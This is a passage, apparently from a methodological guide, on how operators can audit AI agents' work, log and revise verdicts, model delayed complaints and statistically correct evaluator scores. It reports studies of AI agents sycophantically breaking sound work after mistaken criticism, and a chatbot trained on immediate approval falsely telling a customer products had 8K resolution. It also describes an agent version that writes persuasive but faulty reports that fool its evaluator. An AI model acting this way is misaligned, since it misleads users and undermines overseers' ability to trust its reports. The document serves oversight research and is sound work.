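An operator can separate these explanations by having a random sample of uninterrupted runs reviewed. She picks the sample after the runs finish, so neither she nor the agent knows in advance which ones will be reviewed. A reviewer then examines each deliverable closely, without knowing when the run took place or which version of the agent did it, and records whether the agent had needed help.

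Suppose people interrupted 400 of 1,000 runs in spring and 240 of 1,000 in autumn, each time for good reason. The table, which uses invented numbers, extrapolates the review results to all the uninterrupted runs and shows two possible scenarios for autumn.

| | Interrupted runs | Uninterrupted runs that needed help | All runs that needed help | Share of these that people interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
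| Spring | 400 | 100 of 600 (17%) | 500 | 80% |
| Autumn, with less need for help | 240 | 60 of 760 (8%) | 300 | 80% |
| Autumn, with less attention | 240 | 260 of 760 (34%) | 500 | 48% |

The intervention count is the same in both autumns. If people have become less attentive, she will find many more faults in the runs they left alone in the second autumn than in those from the first. She has to review more runs to detect a smaller change.

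The drop from 500 to 300 in the number of runs that needed help could be due to a better agent or easier tasks. To tell which, someone has to rate the difficulty of each task from the request alone. Suppose 250 of the spring tasks were easy and 750 were hard, and 20% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones needed help, for a total of 500. If the autumn tasks were 750 easy and 250 hard, the same rates would give 300 with no improvement in the agent. If the mix stayed the same, at least one of the rates must have fallen.

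Two agents can be compared without difficulty ratings if they are given the same work. *SWE-Together* (2026) does this with a simulated user based on real coding sessions. It scores how much correction each agent needs, weighting explicit corrections more heavily than nudges, and reports this separately from whether the code is right. But a simulated user doesn't get tired or distracted, so the score can't measure what real people overlook.

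A randomised trial can compare how often real users intervene under different conditions. *Wink* (2026) tested a system that corrects a coding agent when it misbehaves. In a live comparison, engineers with the system intervened 4.2% less often per session, a statistically significant difference. Easier tasks probably don't explain this, because both groups worked over the same period. But the system might also have made the agent's remaining mistakes harder to notice, and only a review of uninterrupted sessions in both groups could rule that out.

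Reviewers also need to check a sample of interrupted runs, because some interruptions are unnecessary. If a quarter of the spring interruptions had been unnecessary, 400 runs rather than 500 would have needed help that season, and the improvement by autumn would be smaller than it appears in the table.

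## How can later feedback revise an earlier verdict?

An operator who merges an agent's code may find two weeks later that it damages files. If she then changes "approved" to "rejected" in her log, the entry is correct about the code but no longer shows that the agent's evaluator was wrong. To count false approvals, she needs to keep both judgements, with enough detail to tell whether the later one contradicts the earlier one.

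### Keeping the first verdict

The simplest solution is a log in which people add new entries but never change old ones. Each entry records a judgement, its date, its source, the reason for it and the version of the deliverable it applies to. The agent's verdict is provisional until the operator has checked or used the work. Her considered judgement then confirms or overturns it. She can still overturn a confirmed verdict later, or reinstate one she overturned by mistake.

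The table continues the invented case of a 200-line change that added search and export functions. The operator edited the code before merging it. In this version, she had requested the change mainly for the export function.

| Day | Version | Source | Judgement and reason | Agent's verdict is now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, as delivered | Agent's evaluator | Approved: all tests passed | Provisional |
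| 0 | 2, after her edits | Operator, at delivery | Merged: looks right | Provisional |
| 14 | 2 | Operator, after use | Rejected: export damages files | Provisional |
| 15 | 1 | Operator, running the original | Rejected: same damage | Overturned |

The complaint on day 14 isn't enough to overturn the verdict, because the operator had changed the code herself and might have caused the fault. She overturns it only after finding the same damage in the version the agent had approved.

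The log should also record the criteria for each judgement, since these change too. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of customer-service tasks from tau2-bench, keeps both annotators' original labels, every version of their guidelines and a written reason for each disputed decision. While settling disputes, the researchers added a rule that the agent must still carry out a change the customer has fully confirmed, even if the customer then ends the conversation. Without the older labels and guidelines, nobody could tell whether a label was changed to correct an annotator's mistake or to apply the new rule.

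### Changed requests, partial acceptance and disagreement

Suppose the operator ordered a brief on car charging in the United States and now wants one on Europe. The old verdict stands, and the new request needs its own verdict. A complaint is harder to classify when it concerns something she had wanted all along but never mentioned. One test is whether she would have rejected the work on the day it arrived if she had examined it properly. If so, the verdict was a false approval caused by an unstated requirement. If she would have accepted it then, and only her plans or the facts have changed since, the verdict was right.

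An old approval shouldn't automatically carry over to a new request. *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents with simulated users, guards against this with a program that won't pass the work if its checklist no longer matches the task's requirements.

Partial acceptance calls for a judgement on each part, and another on whether the operator would use the whole deliverable. The annotators in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* judged three aspects of each conversation separately. For example, an agent that correctly got the customer's confirmation but then changed the wrong item would pass on one aspect and fail on the other two. A single verdict of "partly acceptable" would not show which part the evaluator had missed.

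When reviewers disagree, the log should keep both judgements and add a third from an adjudicator. In *AFVE-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models revise their answers, the adjudicator first judges the case without seeing the reviewers' labels. The adjudicator then sees the labels in random order, without the reviewers' names, and records a final decision with the evidence, a reason, their confidence and the time taken. Judging the case before seeing the labels matters because someone who reads two confident opinions first may simply pick one.

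In *UserSWE*, a pass on the reference check overrides a model's opinion that the requirement isn't met. That is reasonable for a factual requirement with a sound test, but it would be a bad rule for the whole deliverable, since METR's maintainers rejected many code changes that had passed their tests. The operator's judgement should decide questions of taste.

### When the complaint is mistaken

Operators can be wrong about facts, for example by misreading a correct figure or blaming the agent for a fault in another program. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, measures two errors an agent can make in response to criticism. A false reversal occurs when the criticism is mistaken and the agent breaks something that was right. A missed correction occurs when the criticism is valid and the fault remains afterwards. An agent could avoid all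 false reversals by ignoring every complaint, so Bui combines the two:

balanced accuracy = (share of good work kept after mistaken criticism + share of faults fixed after valid criticism) ÷ 2

An agent that ignores all criticism scores 50%, and so does one that always gives in, if it breaks all the good work and fixes all the faults.

Bui tested five of Google's Gemini models. In one experiment, the agent judged whether a piece of code met each requirement, read a complaint that named no specific fault, and then judged the unchanged code again. The agents withdrew approval of 12.2% of the requirements that the code did meet. Their confidence fell by roughly the same amount whether or not the code met the requirement. An agent's admission of fault is therefore very weak evidence that a complaint is right, and the operator shouldn't log it as confirmation.

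Bui's remedy has the agent write a private list of claims about its work before it reads the user's reply, each with its evidence and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the reply is a vague complaint and the claims are strong, the agent keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, the agent checks it and changes the work only if it finds an error. Agents using this method reversed their verdict on one of 6,130 satisfied requirements.

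A second experiment used finished reports and calculations. Each of the five models received 15 sound drafts with mistaken criticism and five faulty drafts with valid criticism.

| | No list of claims | List written after the complaint | List written before the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound drafts broken | 41 of 75 | 34 of 75 | 9 of 75 |
| Faulty drafts fixed | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
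| Balanced accuracy | 71% | 75% | 90% |

Timing accounted for most of the difference. When an agent wrote the list after reading the complaint, the list tended to agree with the complaint.

Balanced accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, which they may not be. On these figures, writing the list first would be the worse choice if leaving a fault in place were more than about 11 times as bad as breaking a sound draft. But the difference in missed corrections is one case out of 25, so it may be due to chance.

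Telling an agent to stand firm is a poor way to handle later feedback because it can make the agent reject valid corrections as well as mistaken ones. On exam questions with equal numbers of valid and mistaken hints, stronger instructions to resist made agents reject more of both. In unfinished coding work, Gemini 3.5 Flash left its code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports when it followed this kind of instruction. When it used a list of separate claims instead, it attempted a fix after all 11 valid reports.

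The users in these experiments were simulated, and most of their mistaken complaints were short objections without an example, whereas real complaints often mix valid and mistaken points. Bui also found that an agent sometimes copied a mistaken complaint into a later list as if it were fact. The newest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, broke none of the 15 sound drafts without the list and one with it, so the method may help less as models improve.

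An operator should record the evidence for her original verdict in her log before any complaint arrives. If a complaint disputes the facts, she should overturn the verdict only after somebody has checked the complaint. If the agent has already "fixed" sound work in response to a mistaken complaint, she should log the new version separately, because the original approval was still right.

### Why silence isn't approval

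Many deliverables get no comment. The operator may be satisfied, but she may also have left the file unopened, fixed a fault without telling anyone, or stopped using the agent.

The comments that do arrive can be just as misleading, because the people who comment are rarely typical. Suppose operators are satisfied with 700 of 1,000 deliverables and dissatisfied with 300. The table shows two invented patterns of feedback on this work.

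| Who tends to comment | Satisfied comments | Dissatisfied comments | Dissatisfied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annoyed operators | 70 (10% of 700) | 180 (60% of 300) | 72% |
| Enthusiastic operators | 210 (30% of 700) | 30 (10% of 300) | 12.5% |

The true share is 30% in both cases. Collecting ten times as many comments in the same way would give the same wrong answers and make them look more precise. A change in who comments can also look like a change in quality. For example, if annoyed operators stop using the agent, the dissatisfied share falls even though the agent hasn't improved.

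Operators who use the work more find more of its faults, so an agent that works for a careful operator may have more overturned verdicts than an identical agent whose operator never opens the files. Logging when the operator first opens or runs each deliverable helps, because a lack of complaints before then isn't evidence either way. Most deliverables get no feedback, and only judging a random sample, chosen regardless of complaints, can show how good they are.

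### How long does a verdict stay at risk?

Even if operators eventually reported every fault, recent work would look better than it is because some of its faults wouldn't have surfaced yet. Advertisers have the same problem when they measure what share of clicks lead to a purchase, called a conversion, because some customers buy weeks after clicking. In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), Chapelle modelled whether a click will lead to a conversion and how long that will take. His model can be adapted to overturned verdicts by treating an approved deliverable as the click and the operator overturning it as the conversion.

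Let *p* be the share of approvals that the operator will eventually overturn, and assume that the delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* days. This means that a verdict due to be overturned has the same chance of it each day, however long it has already lasted. After *t* days, a fraction exp(−*t*/*m*) of these verdicts are still standing. The silent deliverables at that point consist of the 1 − *p* whose approval will last and the *p*·exp(−*t*/*m*) whose approval won't. The chance that the operator will still overturn the approval of a silent one is therefore:

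risk = *p*·exp(−*t*/*m*) ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*·exp(−*t*/*m*))

The table applies this to 1,000 approvals made on the same day, with *p* = 0.30 and *m* = 14.

| Day | Overturned so far | Silent | Silent now, overturned later | Risk for a silent deliverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| 7 | 118 | 882 | 182 | 20.6% |
| 14 | 190 | 810 | 110 | 13.6% |
| 28 | 259 | 741 | 41 | 5.5% |
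| 42 | 285 | 715 | 15 | 2.1% |

On day 7, the operator has overturned only 11.8% of the approvals. If she counted silence as acceptance, she would underestimate the eventual share by more than half. She can also work out how long to wait before the risk falls to a level *r* that she can tolerate:

*t* = *m* · ln[*p*(1 − *r*) ÷ (*r*(1 − *p*))]

For a risk of 5%, this gives about 29 days, and for 1%, about 52.

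She doesn't have to wait that long to estimate *p*. With exponential delays, the chance that an overturning has happened by age *t* is 1 − exp(−*t*/*m*), or 39% at seven days and 86% at 28. Suppose she has 500 deliverables at each of these ages and has overturned 189 of the 1,000. The raw share is 18.9%. Dividing 189 by 500 × 0.39 + 500 × 0.86, which is about 629 using the unrounded probabilities, gives an estimate of 30% for *p*. *Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) uses a more general version of this correction that allows for differences between clicks.

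The correction needs a good estimate of the delay, which is difficult to get from recent work. If all the deliverables are a week old, she has seen only the verdicts that were overturned within a week. Their average delay would be about three days, even though the true mean is 14. Using three days in the formula would put *p* at about 13% instead of 30%. She can get a better estimate from older deliverables that she has followed for several months.

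### When the delay model fails

Safari and colleagues list the model's assumptions, and some of them fit verdicts poorly. The model treats the underlying conversion rate as constant, but an agent's error rate can change with each new version. It also assumes that a conversion is permanent, but an operator may reinstate a verdict after finding that her complaint was mistaken.

The assumption that delays are exponential is doubtful even for advertising. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, note that real delays are often periodic and don't follow an exponential curve. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, add that delays differ between advertisers, change over time and are sometimes very long. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback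 Modeling* (2022) describes a public dataset in which over 58.7% of conversions came on the first day and the rest were spread evenly over a long period. An exponential curve fitted to that first day would predict that more than 99% of conversions arrive within a week.

When some faults take much longer than average to surface, a long period without reports is less reassuring than the table suggests. Suppose half the faults take two days to surface on average and half take 26. The mean is still 14 days, but a deliverable with no reported faults after 56 days carries a risk of 2.4%, compared with 0.8% under a single exponential curve. If nobody opens a spreadsheet until the end of the quarter, a lack of reports before then doesn't lower the risk at all.

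Yoshikawa and Imai replace the exponential curve with one learned from the data. The risk formula stays the same, except that the observed share of delays longer than *t* replaces exp(−*t*/*m*). The operator can do this by hand if she has enough past cases of the same kind of work.

A more basic limit is that *p* leaves out faults she never notices or never reports, so a risk of 1% means only that a complaint is unlikely.

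### Judging after the consequences

An operator who rates work on delivery has to guess how it will turn out, and the agent's message can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when the person giving feedback sees the consequences first. RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) is a variant of RLHF, which trains models on human approval.

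Liang and colleagues built chatbots that advised users on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping version, the chatbot had access to the features of three products, such as a television's resolution, but the user had to ask about them. The user then chose a product or bought nothing. A language model played the user and gave comparative feedback, either immediately or after learning how the purchase had turned out. They trained small Llama models on about 10,000 of these comparisons for each task.

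Each choice received a score for its real value, separate from the user's satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction while the real value fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two models had that resolution, when none did. When feedback came after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and real value both rose, and the chatbot truthfully said that no model had 8K resolution.

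Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of two trained shopping chatbots. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after outcomes |
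|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, but the second differed by more than a point. A developer who relied on the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The simulated users in PersonaCUABench also judged some work differently after seeing the result, but the chatbot ratings came from people.

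The study has clear limits as a guide to agents' work. The purchases were hypothetical and covered only ten scenarios, the chatbots gave advice but didn't carry out tasks, and the models were small and are now old. The outcome was also a single fact that one sentence could reveal. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture the consequences of long, complex processes.

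When the consequences of an agent's work are months away, a simulation may expose some faults earlier, for example by running next quarter's figures through a new spreadsheet. The log should label any judgement based on the simulation as simulated and leave the verdict provisional until the operator has used the spreadsheet for real.

### Changing the evaluator's cut-off

Overturned verdicts can also improve the evaluator. The cheapest change is to raise the score that a deliverable needs for approval. Suppose the operator has logged these results, counting only deliverables old enough that few more complaints should come. (The numbers are invented.)

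| Evaluator's score | Approved | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 200 | 10 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 40 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 200 | 90 |

With a cut-off of 0.7, she overturned 140 of 600 approvals, or 23%. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 would have lowered this to 50 of 400, or 12.5%, but it would also have sent another 200 deliverables to a person for review, including 110 she had been willing to keep.

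She can't use this log to judge whether a lower cut-off would be safe, because she never saw the work that scored below 0.7. Complaints can only reveal work the evaluator wrongly approved. To find out how much good work it rejects, she also has to look at some of the work it rejected.

### Teaching the evaluator from corrected cases

A cut-off doesn't help if the evaluator gives bad work a high score. In that case, the operator can add corrected cases to the evaluator's instructions, each with her judgement and her reason for it. The Anthropic developer did something similar, rewriting an evaluator's instructions after disagreeing with some of its verdicts.

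A corrected case should identify the decision that caused the problem and contain only what the evaluator could have known at the time. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) builds such test cases from the published coding sessions in SWE-chat. Each case links a user's later objection to an earlier decision by the agent, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up when the user needed to keep it. A monitoring model then has to find that decision using only the part of the session before the objection, since it could otherwise just repeat the objection.

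One complaint is also a weak basis for a general rule. An operator who returns a brief because it lacks a recommendation may want recommendations in every brief or only in that one. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use a new lesson immediately without trusting it permanently. Its system, StepLearn, is for agents that work on websites or do simulated household tasks, and it learns from what happens in the environment, without operator feedback.

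After an informative step, StepLearn writes down a lesson with three parts: when it applies, what to do, and what should happen as a result. The agent can use the lesson for the rest of the current task, and a second copy goes into a store that the agent can't see. During later tasks, whenever the agent takes an action of the relevant kind, the system records the lesson's prediction before the action and compares it with the result, a method called prequential testing. The task that produced the lesson doesn't count as a test, and each later task counts at most once.

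In the basic version of StepLearn, a lesson becomes available for future tasks once at least two tasks have supported it and at least 67% of the conclusive results are favourable. The system keeps monitoring the lesson and can withdraw it. With GPT-5-mini as the agent, StepLearn completed 59.9% of website tasks and 84.0% of household tasks, compared with 55.6% and 71.3% for the best competing method.

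Zhao and colleagues' main experiments don't show how much of this improvement came from holding lessons back, because they didn't test a version that trusted every lesson immediately. When they removed the later safeguards that withdraw unhelpful lessons, success on household tasks fell from 84.0% to 76.4%. Requiring only two supporting tasks is also a weak test, because a worthless lesson whose prediction came true half the time by chance would pass its first two 25% of the time.

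An operator could adapt the idea to her complaint about the missing recommendation. The agent would add a recommendation when revising that brief. For later briefs, the evaluator would privately predict whether she will object to a missing recommendation. It would adopt a general rule requiring recommendations only after several of her judgements had supported it. During this period, she would need to judge some briefs without recommendations, because otherwise her judgements couldn't show whether she objects to their absence.

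Evaluators can also improve without operator feedback. In one comparison on a marketing task in *Verify by Doing* (2026), the original evaluator treated two candidate results as equivalent. An adapted version also checked the agent's final reply against the request and chose the candidate that later passed an independent check. But this worked because the request stated the requirement, which it wouldn't do for an unstated preference.

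### Retraining on late verdicts

Retraining the evaluator on the log can change how it scores every kind of work, so errors in the log matter more. The main difficulty is deliverables that have received no feedback. Chapelle's model helps decide which of these to treat as final and which to leave out because it is too early to tell. *Real Negatives Matter* (2021) calls cases that only look final "fake negatives" and notes that waiting longer reduces their number. But waiting longer also means training on older data, which is a problem if the agent has changed in the meantime.

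*Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes how some advertising systems immediately label every click as a non-conversion, then add a second copy with the correct label if the customer buys later. If an operator overturns 300 of 1,000 approvals, this method produces 1,300 training cases, of which only 23% are rejections rather than 30%, so the training has to correct for the extra copies. Yoshikawa and Imai instead estimate the chance that each click that hasn't yet converted will do so, and use it as a weight. In the example with a 14-day mean, a deliverable that has had no feedback for a week would count as 79% accepted and 21% rejected.

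A late rejection also doesn't show which part of the work was wrong. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) explain in *RELACE* that training an agent on the final result alone can penalise its useful actions along with its mistakes. Their method weights each action differently, based partly on how much the model's probability for that action rises or falls once it is given the outcome. Similarly, an evaluator trained only on the operator's rejection of a brief with 20 citations might learn to score down all 20 when one was wrong. The reason recorded in the log is therefore as important for training as the verdict.

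After any of these changes, the operator should record a new version number for the evaluator in the log and leave the old verdicts unchanged. She should test the new version on deliverables that weren't used to make the change, because it will probably look better than it is on the complaints she used to correct it.

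## How many operator judgements does it take to correct the agent's scores?

An operator who can't judge every deliverable can judge a random sample and use it to correct the agent's scores. The number of judgements she needs depends on how closely the agent's verdicts match hers, and on whether she wants to estimate an overall acceptance rate, compare two versions or decide whether she can skip reviews. In the earlier example of 1,000 deliverables, the evaluator approved 81%, but the operator would have accepted only 60%.

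### Recovering 60% from 81%

That evaluator approved 95% of the acceptable work (its sensitivity) and rejected 40% of the unacceptable work (its specificity). The formula for the reported share, with the base rate collected into one term, is:

reported share = base rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was meant for disease screening, where a test misses some patients and wrongly flags some healthy people:

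base rate = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.81 + 0.40 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.40 − 1), or 0.21 ÷ 0.35, which is 60%.

Dividing by 0.35 nearly triples any error in the approval rate. If the evaluator had happened to approve 82% of the work instead of 81%, the corrected share would be 62.9% instead of 60%. The specificity is a larger source of error, because the operator has to estimate it from the few bad deliverables in her sample. Suppose she audits 100 deliverables and 40 are bad. On average, the evaluator will have rejected 16 of the 40. If by chance it rejected 19, the corrected share is 67%, and if it rejected 13, the corrected share is 49%.

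With 100 audits, the standard error of the corrected share (the typical size of its sampling error) is about 10 points. If the operator ignored the agent and reported the share of the 100 that she accepted, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or 4.9 points. Using this evaluator with the correction therefore roughly doubles the standard error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives a condition which implies that an evaluator equally accurate on good and bad work must be right more than about 85% of the time before the correction can be more precise than the operator's judgements alone, even with unlimited verdicts from the evaluator.

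The correction works well when the evaluator is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a classifier that marked pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known answers, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The divisor, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was therefore 0.84, so the correction enlarged errors by only about a fifth.

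With a weak evaluator or few labels, the correction can give absurd results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of transaction agents flagged no faults in a batch where people confirmed 23. The correction recovered none of them because there were no flagged faults to rescale.

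### When the error rates shift

The correction still works when the quality of the work changes. If harder tasks lowered the operator's acceptance rate to 30%, the same evaluator would approve 70.5% of the work, and the formula would return 30%. But the correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a new version of the agent does equally good work, but its faults look more plausible, so the evaluator rejects only 30% of the faulty work. Approvals rise to 85%, and the formula with the old error rates gives an acceptance rate of 71%, although the operator still accepts 60%.

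*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives an example in which correcting a judge's scores made a comparison between two models less accurate. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology exam questions, and a larger model judged their answers. According to the answer key, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma, where its sensitivity plus specificity minus one was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 to 49.

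The paper therefore recommends estimating that quantity separately for each model, with a confidence interval, before sharing a correction between them. A clear difference between the estimates is a warning against sharing, but a shared correction can still be wrong when there is no clear difference. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction gave a confident lead to the wrong model.

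### Prediction-powered inference

A different method skips the error rates and measures the gap between agent and operator directly. Prediction-powered inference averages the verdicts over all the work, then adds the average difference between operator and agent in the audit sample:

estimate = approval rate on all work + (operator's acceptance rate in the audit − agent's approval rate in the audit)

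Suppose the agent approves 81% of all deliverables. In a random audit of 100, the agent approved 79 and the operator accepts 57. The estimate of the operator's acceptance rate is 0.81 + (0.57 − 0.79), or 59%. This estimate is right on average even if the agent is a terrible evaluator, because the audit measures the gap on a random part of the same work. But poor evaluations add noise. In this example, the standard error is 4.8 points, only slightly below the 4.9 from the operator's judgements alone.

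A refinement called PPI++ gives the verdicts a weight, *w*:

estimate = operator's acceptance rate in the audit + *w* × (approval rate on all work − approval rate in the audit)

A weight of 1 gives the previous formula, and a weight of 0 leaves out the agent's verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the weight that minimizes the standard error. For yes-or-no verdicts, with the approval rate taken over all the work, this weight equals the operator's acceptance rate for work the agent approved minus the rate for work it rejected. Here that is 570 ÷ 810 minus 30 ÷ 190, or about 0.55. The estimate becomes 0.57 + 0.55 × (0.81 − 0.79), or 58.1%. The formula raises the estimate because the agent approved 79% of the audited work but 81% of all the work.

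What this saves depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the agent's verdicts and the operator's judgements. With *θ* as the operator's acceptance rate and *m* audits, the standard error at the best weight is:

√[*θ*(1 − *θ*) ÷ *m* × (1 − *ρ*² × share of the work not audited)]

The evaluator in the example has a correlation of only 0.44 with the operator, so 100 audits give a standard error of √[0.0024 × (1 − 0.19 × 0.9)], or about 4.5 points. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce this to 2.6 points, but would require an evaluator that is right about 95% of the time on both good and bad work.

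The table gives the number of audits, out of 1,000 deliverables, needed to estimate the agent's long-run acceptance rate with 95% confidence.

| Margin of error | Operator's judgements alone | With verdicts correlated at 0.44 | With verdicts correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 93 | 76 | 19 |
| ±5 points | 369 | 321 | 100 |

The lenient evaluator saves the operator 17 audits in the first row and 48 in the second. The figure of 19 is optimistic because the formula is less reliable for samples that small and the operator would have to estimate the weight from the same few audits.

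Comparing versions takes far more judgements. An operator using only her own judgements would have to audit more than 1,000 deliverables from each of two agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference in acceptance.

### Tests on language-model judges

Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and simulations showed the same. But the older Rogan–Gladen method can reuse error rates measured on different work, while prediction-powered inference needs audits of the work it is estimating. If the operator subtracted the 21-point gap found in the original 1,000 deliverables from the 70.5% approval rate on the harder tasks, she would get 49.5% instead of 30%.

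*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested the Rogan–Gladen correction against real users' preferences. It took votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs. It used a tenth of the votes to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest to calculate the true win rates of six models. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average bias close to zero, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

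However, those intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges in the comparison was accurate enough for the correction to beat the human votes alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The human votes also record which answer people preferred when they read it, so they are closer to satisfaction at delivery than to a considered judgement.

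*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tested prediction-powered inference on exam questions with known answers. With labels for 5% of the GPQA science questions, the estimated ranking of models had a correlation of 0.77 with the true one, and the intervals contained the truth 89% of the time. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8, which fell just outside its interval.

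### Which deliverables should the operator audit?

Both methods depend on how the operator chooses which deliverables to audit. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, that choice must be independent of both the agent's verdict and the true quality, which rules out auditing only the deliverables that drew complaints.

The sample also has to include work that the agent rejected. If the operator audited only approvals, she would accept about 70% of them and might mistake that for the agent's overall rate of 60%. She would also miss the 30 good deliverables among the 190 rejections. If an update made the evaluator reject 300 good deliverables, her audits wouldn't show it.

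A random audit can sample some kinds of work more heavily than others, provided the operator sets the rates in advance and weights the results to match. Suppose the 1,000 deliverables consist of 100 payments, where a fault costs $500, and 900 drafts, where a fault costs $10. If every deliverable were equally likely to be picked, a sample of 100 would contain about ten payments, too few to learn much about the expensive faults. The operator instead audits 50 of each and rejects 10 payments and 21 drafts.

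Each audited payment represents two payments and each audited draft represents 18, so she should estimate 10 × 2 + 21 × 18, or 398 bad deliverables in 1,000, close to 40%. The raw share of 31 in 100 would be too low. Only 20 of the 398 bad deliverables are payments, but those 20 would cost $10,000 of the roughly $13,800 total.

This design makes the estimate for payments more precise but raises the standard error of the overall acceptance rate from 4.9 to 6.3 points. If the operator cared only about the total cost of faults, the best split would be in proportion to each group's size, times the cost of a fault, times the standard deviation of her judgements in that group, which gives about 82 payments and 18 drafts.

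The operator could also let early results decide what to audit next, but fixing the audit rates beforehand is simpler. Most methods that correct automated scores with human judgements assume that the selection doesn't depend on earlier judgements, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which develops a version for rankings without that assumption.

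The operator should judge each audited deliverable before seeing the agent's verdict. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, which, according to the paper, draws people's labels towards that verdict. The audits must also exclude any cases used to improve the evaluator. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge until it agreed with human labels on 80% of 15 cases. It agreed on 51.9% of the full set of 54, which implies about 41% agreement on the other 39.

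### Can higher approvals mean worse work?

Medical researchers face the same question when they test a drug without waiting years to see who survives. They instead measure a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Prentice's 1989 criterion sets out when this is safe. As Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision‐making*, the surrogate must predict the true outcome and capture all of the treatment's effect on it. Patients with the same surrogate result should therefore have the same prospects whether or not they took the drug.

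The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a famous case of a misleading surrogate. It tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden deaths, and it enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. The drugs improved the surrogate but more than doubled the death rate. Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on flecainide or encainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

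For an agent, the new version is the treatment, the verdict is the surrogate and the operator's considered judgement is the true outcome. The criterion requires that, among deliverables with the same verdict, she accepts work from the old and new versions equally often. Suppose the new version writes more persuasive reports but makes more mistakes. The evaluator still approves 95% of its good work, but now also approves 80% of its bad work. (The numbers are invented.)

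| Per 1,000 deliverables | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Operator would accept | 600 | 540 |
| Evaluator approves | 810 | 881 |
| Approved work the operator would accept | 570 (70%) | 513 (58%) |

The agent's approval rate rises by seven points while the operator's acceptance rate falls by six. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates would make the mistake worse, because it would estimate the new version's acceptance rate at 80%. In both versions the operator still accepts work the agent approved more often than work it rejected, so a developer who checked only whether the agent's verdicts predicted the operator's judgements would not notice the problem.

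Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out: a better surrogate result goes with a better outcome, the treatment doesn't worsen the surrogate, and the treatment does no harm among people with the same surrogate result. The new version meets the first two but not the third.

An operator can test the third condition by auditing approved work from both versions. She would need about 240 approved deliverables from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 58%. Finding no difference wouldn't prove there is none. That may be one reason *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline on trial protocols, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

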